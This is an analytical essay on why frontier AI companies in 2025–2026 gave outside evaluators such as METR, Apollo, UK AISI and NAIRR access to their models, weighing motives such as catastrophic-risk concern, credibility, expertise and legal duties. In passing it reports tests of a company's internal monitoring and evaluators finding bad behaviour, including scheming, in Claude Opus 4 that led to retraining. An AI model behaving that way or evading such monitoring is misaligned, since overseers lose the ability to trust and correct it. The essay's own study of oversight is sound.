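Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models in early 2026. Concern about catastrophic risk predicts this choice more clearly than any other incentive does. Testing a model that customers can't buy does little to reassure them, and METR has no government contracts to award.

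The silent exit seems to count against this explanation, because a company worried about catastrophe should want the public to know when a developer abandons an assessment. However, METR reported that it offered the exit because its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and it did not disclose whether any of them had asked for one. The exit is therefore evidence of what METR thought the companies might want, but not that they would have declined to take part without it.

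The companies did accept a real loss of control, because none of them could veto the public report.

METR's account also suggests that individual employees matter. METR thanked staff at each company for their substantial effort and reported that an Anthropic employee had started the separate exercise in which a METR researcher tested the company's internal monitoring. Such employees may worry about catastrophe more than the executives who approve their work.

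The rival explanation is that the companies wanted public credibility. The four companies could present themselves as open to scrutiny, while METR avoided inviting comparisons between them and accepted most redactions. This explanation is strongest for Meta, which launched Muse Spark between the end of the pilot and the publication of METR's report. The index's reviewers gave Meta an F for its preparations against extreme risks, while Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. They also noted that Meta had begun to engage with those risks, so its participation could be part of a genuine change.

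Anthropic's later behaviour gives more support to the first explanation. In October it had the right to redact METR's harsh review of its risk report, but it removed nothing. A company that wanted only an endorsement would have had a reason to cut the worst criticism.

### Small pledges to NAIRR

OpenAI promised NAIRR $1.25 million in credits and other access to its models, and Anthropic offered Claude to 10 climate researchers. The most likely motive was to improve their standing with the government. The president had ordered NSF to launch the project within 90 days, and policy executives from both companies supplied statements for its announcement. If Anthropic had been looking for new staff or safety research, it would have had little reason to limit its offer to climate science.

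These choices are weak evidence of the companies' incentives because they gave outsiders so little. A company could give that much for almost any reason, including a policy employee's wish to be polite.

The best rival explanation, that NAIRR mainly needed computing, doesn't account for how little access OpenAI and Anthropic offered to their own models.

Cost doesn't seem to be the whole reason either. In 2026 OpenAI offered free accounts to 100,000 academics, worth up to $240 million in total at normal prices, or about 190 times its NAIRR pledge. OpenAI was much larger by then, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in generosity, but NSF's list still showed the original pledge. OpenAI and Anthropic were both more generous in programmes they ran themselves, where they could set the terms, attract new users and, in Anthropic's case, use the recipients in advertising.

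### How much the law explains

Some access that looks voluntary could be a response to new legal duties. The European and Californian rules matter most because both took effect while these channels were developing.

The EU's code for complying with the AI Act sets terms for outside evaluation, which the Future of Life Institute summarises:

- Signatories must use qualified independent evaluators, unless they have shown that the model is about as safe as an existing one or can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.
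- Evaluators need adequate access, information, time and resources. The code's examples of access include a model's internal states, its word probabilities, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission in a way that undermines the tests.

California's SB 53 requires less. When a large developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises how far third-party evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require it to involve any. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require the same disclosure.

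The EU duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Published testing times show no clear jump at any of these dates. In spring 2025, outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and 15 days with o3. After the EU duties began, testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. After SB 53 took effect, Apollo first received Claude Opus 4.6 12 days before its launch, and the longest test of GPT-5.5 lasted two to three weeks.

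Two METR reports from September 2026, the month after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, each describe 10 business days of access to an Anthropic model. That may be an improvement on the week that other testers had with earlier models, though those testers were asking different questions. It is half the 20 business days that are appropriate for most evaluations under the code.

The depth of access didn't clearly change either. The institute's survey listed five levels of access for companies to choose from. OpenAI and Meta chose the third, a model with reduced safeguards and no filters, and Google DeepMind chose the second. No company reported either of the two deeper levels, unrestricted fine-tuning and direct access to the model's internal states.

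Comparing Meta and Mistral also suggests that signing the code made little difference. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign, yet it named eight outside organisations that had worked on Muse Spark. Mistral signed, but the institute found no public mention of outside testing for its flagship model. Mistral may have had a valid exemption, and Meta still has to comply with the AI Act itself.

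SB 53 can't explain why companies began to disclose outside testing, because OpenAI had published Apollo's findings on o1 in December 2024 and Anthropic had published Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The law may still stop companies from abandoning the practice. xAI would be a good test of this, since it had disclosed the least. Its report on Grok 4.1 didn't mention outside testers, but that wasn't a breach because the report came out in November 2025, before the duty to disclose began.

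The largest change of 2026 was that outsiders began to examine whole companies, which neither set of rules clearly required. Companies may have been preparing for Illinois's annual audits, which begin in 2028. The auditors will be entitled to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the law. The developer must publish a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A company that hosts METR now can learn how to handle such an audit, and may influence what regulators consider normal.

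Federal pressure was also growing. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Six days later, Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access and linked it to the White House accord the company had signed. Pressure from Washington and the prospect of later laws therefore explain the new access better than the duties already in force do.

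### What outsiders can't see

Judging a company's motives requires knowing what options it had, and much of that is secret. The clearest example is the federal framework for early access. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners. If the framework excluded them, Anthropic's decision on UK AISI could have followed from rules it had accepted; otherwise, Anthropic had more freedom to decide.

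In The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, pointed out that the public can't examine the quality or relevance of the benchmarks companies have to meet. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company that passes a government review put its launch at serious risk or went through an easy formality.

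Refusals are even harder to find. METR tells its staff not to confirm that they lack access to a model, so if a developer refused METR access, the public might never hear about it. A list of completed tests therefore makes the industry look more willing to grant access than it is.

The published lists also omit some tests. Google told the Future of Life Institute that Apollo had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Apollo's list of published assessments includes no Google model.

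Testers also influence which evaluations happen and which results are published. According to OpenAI's survey response, METR decided not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because it lacked the capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. OpenAI also wrote that some evaluators, including CAISI and UK AISI, prefer to keep some of their findings private. Outsiders could therefore wrongly blame the company for a missing test or an unpublished result.

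Motives can also be mixed within one decision, and the signed agreement won't reveal which employees wanted what.

Companies may also have motives outside the six. A company might open its models simply because its competitors have, which could help explain why four developers joined the same pilot. With so few companies and so many events in 2026, imitation is hard to distinguish from a response to shared pressure.

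### A judgement on each channel

The remaining channels need less argument.

Developers seem to have METR test individual models mainly for public credibility. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied primarily on information from Anthropic and used its own tests as a supplement. Anthropic therefore learned less about the model than it would have from a tester who brought new evidence, but it could print an outsider's conclusion in its safety report. METR's skill in interpreting a developer's evidence still has some value to the developer, so the desire for outside expertise remains a reasonable alternative explanation.

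The need for outside expertise better explains why developers contract evaluators. Developers hire specialists in virology, hacking and AI scheming, often pay them, and give some of them models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic retrained Claude Opus 4 after its own tests and Apollo's found the same bad behaviour. OpenAI's dispute with Apollo in November shows that control over information can quickly become more important than expertise when an evaluator wants to study training.

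UK AISI also offers expertise, and Anthropic and OpenAI both made changes because of weaknesses it found in their safeguards. The September episode shows that expertise isn't enough to secure access when the US government objects.

Anthropic's fellowship is the clearest example of the talent and research motive, because more than a third of past fellows joined the company. OpenAI's fellowship is too new to judge by its results. Both companies' credit programmes also fit that motive, since they have open applications, small awards and topics the companies consider useful. But the awards cost so little that they are weak evidence of any motive.

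| Channel | Best-supported incentive | Main rival | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Standing with government | Outside expertise | High since June 2026, moderate before |
| UK AISI | Outside expertise, within limits set by Washington | Public credibility | Moderate |
| METR's model tests | Public credibility | Outside expertise | Moderate |
| METR's company assessments | Concern about catastrophic risk | Public credibility | Moderate for Anthropic, low for the others |
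| Contracted evaluators | Outside expertise | Public credibility | Moderate |
| NAIRR | Standing with government | NAIRR's greater need for computing | Low |
| Companies' own credits | Talent and research | Public credibility | Low |
| Fellowships | Talent and research | Public credibility | High for Anthropic, low for OpenAI |

The table omits control over information and cost because it is a reason to limit access, and it affects the terms of almost every channel. Companies usually choose the tester, keep some power over what the tester publishes, and allow less time than the EU code recommends.

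No single incentive explains why companies grant access in the first place, but their most expensive concessions followed intervention by the US government. OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 by 13 days, and Anthropic kept Fable 5 offline for 19 days. A developer can also give up revenue without an order, as Anthropic did earlier when it chose to keep Mythos Preview from the public. But there is no public example of a developer postponing a launch because a private evaluator, an academic or the British government needed more time.
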